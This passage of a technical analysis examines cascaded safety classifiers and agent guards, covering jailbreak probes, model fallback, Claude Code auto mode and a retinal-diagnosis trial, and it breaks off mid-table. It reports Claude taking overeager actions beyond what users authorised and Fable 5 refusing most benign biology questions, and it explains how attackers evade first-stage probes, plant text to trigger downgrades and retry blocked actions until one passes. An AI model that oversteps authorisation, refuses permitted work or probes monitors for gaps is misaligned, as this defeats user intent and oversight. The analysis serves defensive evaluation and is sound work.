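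Using only certified networks does not remove the problem. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades that try several certified networks in a fixed order and return the label of the first one that produces a certificate. Suppose the first network labels an image benign but can't prove that the label is stable, and the second certifies it as harmful. The cascade returns "harmful" with a certificate. For a slightly altered copy, the first network may certify "benign", so the cascade returns "benign". The cascade's certificate for the original image is therefore false, even though both networks' certificates are true.

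Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that searches for such altered copies and ran it on existing cascades for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, it succeeded on 88% of the images that the cascade had labelled correctly and certified. One cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 97%, but it labelled 11% of images correctly under the attack. A cascade of two certified filters keeps its guarantee for an item if both certify the same label, because an altered copy then gets that label whichever filter answers. Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote among the networks, with a certificate for the vote as a whole.

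### When the selector itself abstains

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses randomized smoothing for both the selector and the certified network. This method labels an item by a vote over noisy copies of it. The selector picks the certified network if that network's entropy is below a threshold on most copies. Either vote could be misleading, so each gets half of the 0.1% total allowed error. There are three cases, because the selector's vote can go for the certified network, go against it, or be too close to call.

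| Selector's vote | Label that the system returns | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly for the certified network | That network's label, or none if its own vote is too close | The smaller of the two radii |
| Clearly for the core network | The core network's label | 0 |
| Too close to call | The label on which both networks agree, or none if they disagree | 0 |

An altered copy near the edge of the radius can move the selector's vote into the third row. If the two networks then disagree, the system abstains. Letting through inputs on which it abstains makes its radius smaller than the published one, as with a single smoothed classifier.

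The table shows results on ImageNet with noise of 0.5. Raising the entropy threshold sends more images to the certified network.

| Entropy threshold | Images sent to the certified network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 42.2% |

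At a threshold of 0.1, the system loses 3.4 points of natural accuracy and reaches two thirds of the certified network's certified accuracy when used alone. The test used 500 images, so the 28.2% has a margin of error of about four points either way. The pairing doesn't save computing, because the certified network still has to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

Inputs that go to the core network have a certified radius of 0, so even an invisible change may alter the label. The code page for eth-sri's 2021 system, *ACE*, advises against trying to certify the core because this is "usually neither feasible nor successful". With a threshold of 0.1, about half of the images have no guarantee, and they are the ones that are hardest for the certified network. An attacker whose harmful image goes to the core needs only to fool an ordinary network.

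An operator who cares mainly about misses can drop the selector and block every item that either network labels harmful. The core network then can't override the certified one, so each certified "harmful" label keeps its full radius. However, the system also blocks every benign item that either network mislabels, which raises the false-block rate.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

AI laboratories use a second model mainly to save compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks, which refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that screens all traffic using little compute and runs a more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. It targets requests for help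 with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes an answer. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe takes almost no extra compute. It updates its score with every token and averages over recent tokens, so a single odd word can't trigger it. If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. The system refuses only if the weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, is too high.

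Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. They tested both on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A combination of the two let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a combination of two ordinary classifiers.

In a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The false-block rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, and presumably lower because some of the flags would have been correct.

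The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, and each of those answers had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
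| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The approach clearly saves computing, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing. The improvement in refusal rate is smaller than it looks in the headline comparison with 0.38%, because the previous generation, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Two of the earlier systems also refused less than the final one.

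The evidence on detection is thin because the counts are small. If the final system were as weak as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some rounds. Still, in about 1,700 hours of trying, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

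These counts don't separate the probe's misses from the classifier's. The closest figure for the probe's misses comes from a test of the probe alone. When it was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the recorded attacks succeeded. In production the probe escalates far more than 0.1% of traffic, so it should miss fewer of those attacks, but new attacks may evade it more often.

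Cunningham and colleagues also describe OpenAI's two-stage system, whose first stage filters for topics such as biology rather than for jailbreaks. A topic filter sends many harmless biology questions to the more compute-intensive second classifier. But it probably misses fewer harmful requests, since a disguised request is often easier to recognise as biology than as an attack.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

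In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, a language model alone decides. The probe can therefore flag a prompt by itself, unlike Anthropic's probe.

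Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate. This can be consistent with the assumption that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, because the weights apply to rates and harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a weight of ten on the false-positive rate makes one miss as bad as about 100 false blocks.

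The table gives the error rates of the probe they selected and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
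| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Flash is better on every prompt, so a cascade can beat both. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share raised the error again, because Flash then replaced decisions on which the probe was more reliable. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beats Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably comes from a different setting, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. They warn that the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the ranking could change with more data.

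This work informed the misuse probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Such a cascade is weakest on the stories in the last row. Flash misses only half as many of them as the probe does, but it can't catch any that score below the lower threshold.

### First-stage misses are final

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, 100 of them harmful. The first stage escalates 90 of the harmful requests and 460 of the benign ones, or 5.5% of the traffic, the same share as in Anthropic's trial. The second stage blocks 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the benign ones.

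The first stage lets 10 harmful requests through and the second lets through 4.5 on average, so the miss rate is 14.5%. The second stage blocks 4.6 benign requests, a false-block rate of 0.046%. In general, if the first stage fails to escalate a share $m_1$ of the harmful items and escalates a share $e$ of the benign ones, and the second stage misses a share $m_2$ and wrongly blocks a share $b_2$ of what it receives, then

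$$\text{miss rate} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = e\,b_2 .$$

The second stage's false blocks count only on the few benign items that reach it, whereas every first-stage miss counts in full.

| Change to the example | Miss rate | False-block rate | Sent to the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 0.046% | 5.5% |
| Second stage misses half as many | 12.3% | 0.046% | 5.5% |
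| Second stage never errs | 10% | 0% | 5.5% |
| First stage escalates 97 harmful and 920 benign | 7.9% | 0.093% | 10.2% |
| Second stage reads everything | 5% | 1% | 100% |

Escalating twice as many benign requests to catch seven more harmful ones reduces misses more than making the second stage perfect would. If a miss has a loss of 100 and a false block has a loss of 1, this lowers the total loss from 1,455 to 794, not counting compute. Sending every request to the second stage lowers the loss further, to 599, but takes about 9,000 more calls. That is worthwhile only if the loss assigned to the compute for each call is less than about a fiftieth of the loss from a false block.

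The figure of 1% false blocks is optimistic. Benign requests that the first stage escalates look suspicious, so the second stage probably blocks a larger share of them than of ordinary benign traffic. Because the system blocks only what both stages flag, it never blocks more benign requests than the second stage would if it read everything, but it also misses at least as many harmful ones.

An upper threshold like Google DeepMind's changes the result slightly. If the first stage directly blocks the 40 most blatant harmful requests, along with 5 benign ones, the miss rate falls to 12.5% because the second stage has fewer chances to let a harmful request through. The false-block rate rises to 0.096%, and the total loss falls to about 1,260. The real gain is likely to be smaller, since a second stage would rarely miss the most blatant requests.

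All of this assumes that attackers don't adapt. If they reuse a wording that scores low on the probe, $m_1$ rises towards 100% for those requests, however good the second stage is. An operator can limit this by escalating a random sample of the traffic the probe passes, which shows what the probe misses.

### Answering with a less capable model

A system can also answer a flagged request with a weaker model. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. If a classifier flags a request about biology, for example, a Claude Opus model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so can't give a malicious user as much help. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* calls the checks "deliberately conservative" and warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers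 them. A flag is therefore closer to an abstention than to a finding of harm.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the system reruns a blocked request on a weaker model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. On a help page about Fable 5, Anthropic says Opus 5 takes requests about biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 takes those about offensive hacking. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so someone who plants alarming text on a web page could downgrade a user's conversation even if the user's own request was harmless.

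The fallback depends on which model the user chose. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that offensive hacking requests to Opus 5 go to a fallback model but biology requests do not, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

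A fallback to a weaker model needs its own expected loss, because its answer is neither a refusal nor the strong model's answer. Suppose the weaker model's answer to a harmful request causes a loss of 5, instead of 100 for the strong model's, and its answer to a benign request causes a loss of 0.1, instead of 1 for a refusal. The expected loss is $5p + 0.1(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the request is harmful. This is lower than the expected loss of a full answer when $p$ is above about 0.1%, and lower than that of a refusal when $p$ is below about 15%. The fallback has the same expected loss as a free reviewer who stops 95% of harmful requests and blocks 10% of benign ones.

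The benefit depends on how much less harmful and how much less useful the weaker model is. If it did half as much harm as the stronger model and deprived benign users of half as much help as a refusal would, using it would be no better than choosing at random, with equal odds, between refusing and answering with the stronger model. The miss rate and false-block rate don't capture these differences, because both count each request as either stopped or let through. A developer could count the same fallback answers as stopped in a safety test and as answered in a usefulness test.

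### Benchmark scores "with fallback"

Evaluators who tested Fable 5 had to decide how to score the requests it would not answer, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what they did. Anthropic's own apps automatically switched these requests to Opus 4.8, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event that evaluators had to search for. In Anthropic's developer API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator turned on the fallback.

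Vals AI, which tests models for practical work, published two sets of scores, one using the fallback and one counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

The two scores also put bounds on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It refused at most 44.4%, since it answered 55.56% correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. Across all of Vals AI's main index, the treatment of refusals hardly changed the score (75.14% versus 74.92%).

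On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the three pass rates are consistent only if Opus 4.8 took over about 15%. The 35% probably counts something else, such as refusals that didn't lead to a switch.

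When Fable 5 launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published only a blended score for it on its ten-test index. Fable 5 led the index with 64.9, and Opus 4.8 answered on about 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis again used Anthropic's fallback, which wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The first percentage is a share of tasks and the second a share of tokens, so comparing them doesn't show whether the fallback became rarer.

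The blended score is useful to a buyer whose work resembles the benchmark. Anthropic says fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Artificial Analysis recorded it on 2% of office-type tasks and 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist who pays for Fable 5 would therefore get most specialist answers from an Opus model, so that model's biology scores would be a better guide for them.

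## An agent guard that asks the user

A second model can judge whether an agent's action looks dangerous, but not whether the user wants it. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a guard that can ask the user. Before the agent makes a tool call, the guard reads the user's task, the steps so far, any stored notes on the user's preferences and the proposed call. It then labels the call EXECUTE, ASK or REFUSE, and for ASK it also writes the question.

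### Labels, records and scores

EXECUTE covers reads and small changes with contained effects. REFUSE covers actions that are unacceptable whoever requests them, such as leaking internal data, destroying audit records or stealing credentials. ASK covers five patterns in between:

- a missing detail, such as a payment with no amount
- unclear authority
- a single irreversible action with a large effect
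- a target that matches several objects
- a state that nobody has checked, such as closing a ticket on the assumption that someone resolved it

To collect examples, Chen and colleagues had an agent complete office tasks on working copies of real software, including an accounting system and a password manager. The agent made no safety judgements. Two language models labelled each step. Chen and colleagues settled the disagreements and audited the whole test set, for which they report 92% human agreement. The corpus has 9,203 records, 4,575 of them from eight of these services and the rest from five public benchmarks. The training set has 7,767 records and the test set has 1,436, of which 38.2% are labelled EXECUTE, 34.0% ASK and 27.7% REFUSE.

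On the test set, the guard asked on 5.05% of EXECUTE actions (the over-asking rate) and executed 4.96% of ASK actions (the under-asking rate). It refused 92.7% of REFUSE actions, and its overall accuracy was 91.0%. The strongest general models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 70% to 73% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 over-asked on only 3.7% of EXECUTE actions but under-asked on more than 57% of ASK actions. Part of the gap arises because the guard learned the labelling rules from thousands of examples, whereas the general models got a short summary in their prompt.

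Neither rate counts acceptable actions that the guard refuses outright, but the accuracy figure implies that there are some. Of the guard's 129 errors on the test set, about 81 were over-asks, under-asks or missed refusals. The other 48 or so must be EXECUTE or ASK actions that it refused, which is more than the 28 or so on which it asked needlessly.

Chen and colleagues kept one service, the email system Mailu, out of training. The guard was 85.4% accurate on Mailu's 198 records, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of nine records. The guard's under-asking rate rose to 7.7%, and its over-asking rate more than tripled, to 16.5%.

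The comparison on Mailu is less reliable than it looks because the published rates don't all fit the same labels. The guard's rates fit 97 EXECUTE, 39 ASK and 62 REFUSE records exactly. But Claude's over-asking rate of 11.54% is impossible with 97 EXECUTE records, since 11 errors would give 11.34% and 12 would give 12.37%. That rate fits 9 errors in 78 records. Chen and colleagues may have scored some of the models against earlier labels.

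### What the threshold moves

The guard gives each label a probability, written $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$ for EXECUTE, ASK and REFUSE. If REFUSE is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it ignores $p_R$ and calculates

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}.$$

The guard executes the action if $q_E$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, and otherwise asks the user. An operator can therefore change $\tau$ to make the guard ask more or less often without retraining it, and the share of REFUSE actions that it refuses stays the same.

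Chen and colleagues describe three operating points. The autonomous one has a low threshold and over-asks on at most 5% of EXECUTE actions. The conservative one has a high threshold and under-asks on at most 5% of ASK actions. The balanced one, at $\tau = 0.68$, minimises the sum of the over-ask and under-ask rates, and the test-set figures above come from it. It meets the conservative condition and misses the autonomous condition by only 0.05 points, so these conditions barely distinguish the three points. Chen and colleagues also chose 0.68 on the test set itself, so the two rates are slightly optimistic.

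The balanced threshold is 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. It minimises the sum of two error rates, regardless of how much damage an error does. The password manager's higher value therefore shows only that the guard's EXECUTE scores run too high there, although Chen and colleagues read the differences as riskier services settling at more cautious thresholds. An operator who also thinks that mistakes with passwords are worse should go above 0.78.

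The number of harmful actions that run can change even when the refusal rate stays fixed. The guard fails to refuse about 7.3% of REFUSE actions, and each of these gets either EXECUTE or ASK. Lowering $\tau$ can change some of them from ASK to EXECUTE without changing the refusal rate. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes another guard for agents that use tools, reports a stronger result. Moving its thresholds didn't change the share of unsafe plans it caught, because fixed rules and checks on the arguments of each call flagged every unsafe plan in the test, whatever its risk score. The paper notes that the choice of threshold would matter if there were more plans of medium risk.

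### Uncertainty and missing consent

Chen and colleagues trace their three-way choice back to the reject option, but the comparison only partly fits. A classifier with a reject option abstains because it can't tell which label is right. In one test case, a user tells the agent to record an $18,000 payment because "some say" a client will wire the money today. The guard gives ASK a probability of 0.964, so the label is hardly in doubt, but nothing confirms that the payment exists.

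Uncertainty shrinks as a classifier improves, and under Chow's rule a classifier that was certain and right about every item would never abstain. But a perfect version of this guard would still ask about 34% of the actions in the test set. If an evaluator counted those questions as abstentions, the perfect guard's coverage would be 66%, and a guard could exceed that only by making mistakes. It is better to count ASK as a third answer that can be right or wrong, as the over-asking and under-asking rates do.

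Users can avoid these questions by giving consent in advance, whereas a better classifier would still have to ask them. In another test case, an agent is about to create a public link, with no password or expiry date, to a customer document. If the user's stored notes require both, the correct label is ASK. If the notes approve a link without a password for that document, the correct label is EXECUTE. The guard got both right, with probabilities of 0.985 and 0.978. Notes never change a REFUSE label, because an attacker might have planted them.

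General models used the notes badly. Chen and colleagues made pairs of records that are identical except for a note in one that changes the correct label. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 72.5% of the records without the note and 56.5% of those with it. The guard was right on 88.4% without the note and 87.0% with it. In a separate test on 100 cases, contradictory or outdated notes cut the guard's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

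The reject option does fit when the guard can't tell whether an action is harmless or harmful, but the guard's rule has no outcome for that case. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for EXECUTE, 0.08 for ASK and 0.42 for REFUSE. REFUSE isn't the most probable label, and $q_E$ is 0.86, so the guard executes the action. With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false block, executing has an expected loss of at least 42 and refusing one of at most 0.58. Such splits may be rare because the guard's probabilities are often extreme, but extreme probabilities can also be wrong. In one case, the guard let an agent make someone an administrator based on a second-hand approval, with a probability of 0.892 for EXECUTE. It would have asked only if the threshold on $q_E$ had been above 0.92.

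Who should resolve a guard's doubt depends on what the doubt is about. If it is unclear which of two similarly named files the user meant, the user is the right person to ask. If the doubt is about whether the user may do something at all, a manager would be a better choice, because the user's own authority is in question. If the agent hasn't checked the current state of something, it can often look it up itself. If the guard flags a possible attempt by the user to hide an overdue invoice from the accounts, the user is the wrong person to ask.

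### Counting ASK as a block and as a pass

Some systems have nobody to ask, such as an agent running overnight. The table gives the guard's results at the balanced threshold under three handling rules. Some figures are ranges because the published error rates don't show how all the errors divide between the other two labels.

| What the system does with ASK | REFUSE actions that run | ASK actions that run without approval | EXECUTE actions stopped |
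|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the action | 0–7.3% | 5% | 5–14% |
| Lets the action run | 7.3% | 90–100% | 0–9% |
| Asks a user who always decides correctly | 0–7.3% | 5% | 0–9% |

Computing the miss rate and the false-block rate requires classifying each action as harmful or benign, but an ASK action can't be classified without knowing what the user wants. If the user would approve all ASK actions, they count as benign, and the false-block rate is about 50% if the system blocks them and 4.6% if it lets them run. If the user would approve none, they count as harmful, and the miss rate is 3–6% if the system blocks them and 53–58% if it lets them run. In most real cases the user would approve some of them, but a test set that records only the label ASK doesn't show how many.

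### Whether users read what they approve

Human-factors research has long linked frequent confirmation prompts to alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The latter also reports that 62% of users had at some point either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

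If 97% of prompts concern safe commands, a careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users are paying attention, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many users catch them.

Anthropic tested how often users reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

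The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so combining their judgement with the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. They caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The 5% estimate is rough because it rests on six catches, but it fits the earlier concern that what misleads a filter may also mislead a reviewer.

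One weakness of the study is that Anthropic ran it on its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. They knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The result doesn't show how often they would have rejected safe commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because developers choose their own mode and the comparison leaves out every session the systems didn't flag.

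### When asking amounts to a pass

Letting through every request the invented filter abstained on gave a miss rate of 20%, and a careful reviewer brought it down to 6.5%. A user who stops 13.6% of harmful requests catches 2 of the 15 that the filter left undecided, for a miss rate of 18%. A user who stops 5% after 50 prompts catches fewer than one, and the miss rate is above 19%. The system still interrupts the user 411 times. Under the earlier condition on reviewers, if the user who stops 13.6% of harmful requests also rejects 3% of benign ones, asking is worthwhile for some items only if a prompt is less than about a tenth as bad as a false block.

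The same arithmetic shows that a better guard helps such a user little. The table gives the share of unwanted actions that run, among actions that need the user's consent, assuming the guard either executes each one or asks.

| Guard's under-asking rate | User stops 90% of unwanted actions | User stops 13.6% | User stops 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (*Safety Sentry*) | 14% | 87% | 95% |
| 57% (DeepSeek-V3) | 61% | 94% | 98% |

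The better guard cuts the share from 61% to 14% with an attentive user, and from 94% to 87% with the average tester. The figures could be worse in practice, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many unwanted actions look routine.

Even an over-asking rate that looks low can use up the user's attention, on which the under-asking rate depends. The guard asks about roughly a third of all actions on the test set, but real work contains a larger share of routine steps. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,500 are routine and 490 need consent. At the test-set rates, the guard prompts the user for about 480 of the routine actions and around 450 of those that need consent, so about half of the prompts are unnecessary. At the Mailu over-asking rate of 16.5%, more than three quarters are unnecessary.

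Users may read a prompt more carefully when it asks for a larger decision. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger.

### When auto mode returns to the user

Auto mode lets harmless actions such as file reads and edits inside the project run without a check, and sends the rest to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower pass with written reasoning reviews what it flags.

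| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The "overeager" column covers 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, so the 17% is uncertain, with a range of about 8% to 30%. In a later test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

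In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier is thus weak on questions that only the user can answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. For those actions, the system behaves like a guard that lets its ASK cases through.

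When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. The system asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it stops the agent, which amounts to blocking.

With 0.4% of ordinary actions blocked, three chance blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries if the errors were independent. A return to the user is therefore a strong sign that the agent keeps attempting a kind of action that the classifier blocks. But the limit also gives the agent several attempts. If an agent tried three variants of an unauthorised action and the classifier missed each with a probability of 17%, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Errors on similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower the 43%.

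These returns are much less frequent than prompts for every command would be, so a user who gets one is more like a tester early in a session than one who has already answered fifty prompts. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command.

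## Ungradable images in a trial of autonomous diagnosis

Medical tests sometimes give no result, and regulators and journals have rules on how researchers should report this. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, can return "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images.

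A patient with the disease corresponds to a harmful item in a safety filter, and a positive result, which sends the patient to an eye specialist, corresponds to a block. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who get a positive result, or one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who get a negative result, or one minus the false-block rate.

### How the trial worked

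*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease at 10 US primary care practices. IDx, which made the system, funded the trial, and an outside contractor held the software and the results until the trial ended.

Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. One algorithm in IDx-DR checks picture quality and another looks for disease. If the quality was too low, the operator tried again, up to three attempts in all. If all three failed, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and made up to three more attempts. After six failures, the result was "insufficient quality".

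Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote, without seeing IDx-DR's result. This grade is the reference standard and serves as the true class.

The retries removed most of the abstentions. Of the patients who got a result, 64.7% got it on the first attempt and 23.6% needed the drops. Without the drops, about 27% of patients with a reference grade would have had no result, instead of 3.9%.

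### The patients left out

Of the 900 patients, 892 completed all the procedures and 852 of those had a reference grade.

| IDx-DR's result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated accuracy on the 819 patients with both a result and a reference grade. They report a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 90.7% and an "imageability" of 96.1%, which is the share of the 852 patients who got a result. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Most of the difference in specificity comes from adjusting for a change partway through the trial, when the team began to recruit patients with high blood sugar to find enough disease.

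Later papers often omit the smaller denominator. Both *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* report the accuracy figures as based on 900 patients.

The accuracy figures leave out 73 patients who completed the procedures, and these patients differed from the 819 who were analyzed. Of the 73, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that the readers couldn't grade, compared with 10% of the 819. The analysis left out 12.8% of Black patients and 6.1% of white patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but by the printed counts, a gap this large between these two groups would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times.

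### Counting the 33 ungradable patients

Under the instructions in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online record that reproduces the FDA's decision summary, clinics send a patient with a positive result straight to an eye care provider. A patient with no result must have an immediate retest or a referral. If the drops have already failed, the patient should see an eye care provider, because the cause may be cataract or severe diabetic eye disease.

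The clinic therefore escalates patients with ungradable images, just as it escalates those who test positive. For this device, counting an ungradable patient as positive matches what the clinic does.

| Treatment of the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from the count | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Count as positive | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Count as negative | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
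| Count every one as an error | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

If clinics follow the instructions, the system refers slightly more of the diseased patients to a specialist than the raw figures suggest, and about three percentage points more of the healthy ones. Referring the 33 patients leads to 2.3 unnecessary referrals for each diseased patient reached (23 to 10), whereas the invented filter blocked 26 benign requests for each extra harmful one. Unnecessary referrals also add little burden in this setting because, according to the FDA's summary, people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway.

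A referral helps only if the patient goes, and according to Abràmoff and colleagues fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. If half of the patients with ungradable images skipped the referral and everyone with a positive result went, sensitivity in practice would be 85.6%. The specialist may also miss the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. The trial's sensitivity measures the share of patients with the disease who are referred, which may be higher than the share who are eventually diagnosed correctly.

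Dropping the 33 patients assumes they resemble the others. Abràmoff and colleagues call the share with disease (10 of 33, or 30%) comparable to the share among analysed patients (24%). Simel's check gives an odds ratio of 1.4, well below the invented filter's 4.2. But with only 33 patients, the true ratio could lie between about 0.6 and 2.9, so we can't tell whether they resemble the others.

### An update that answers fewer patients

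Results for a later version of IDx-DR show how leaving out abstentions can make a system look better. A 2022 record at Innolitics describes rerunning images from 850 of the trial's patients through version 2.3. Sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%, while the share of patients with a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. Only a few whole-number counts fit these percentages, and the counts below are derived from them.

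| Version | Patients with a result | Disease found | Disease missed | Healthy patients cleared | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
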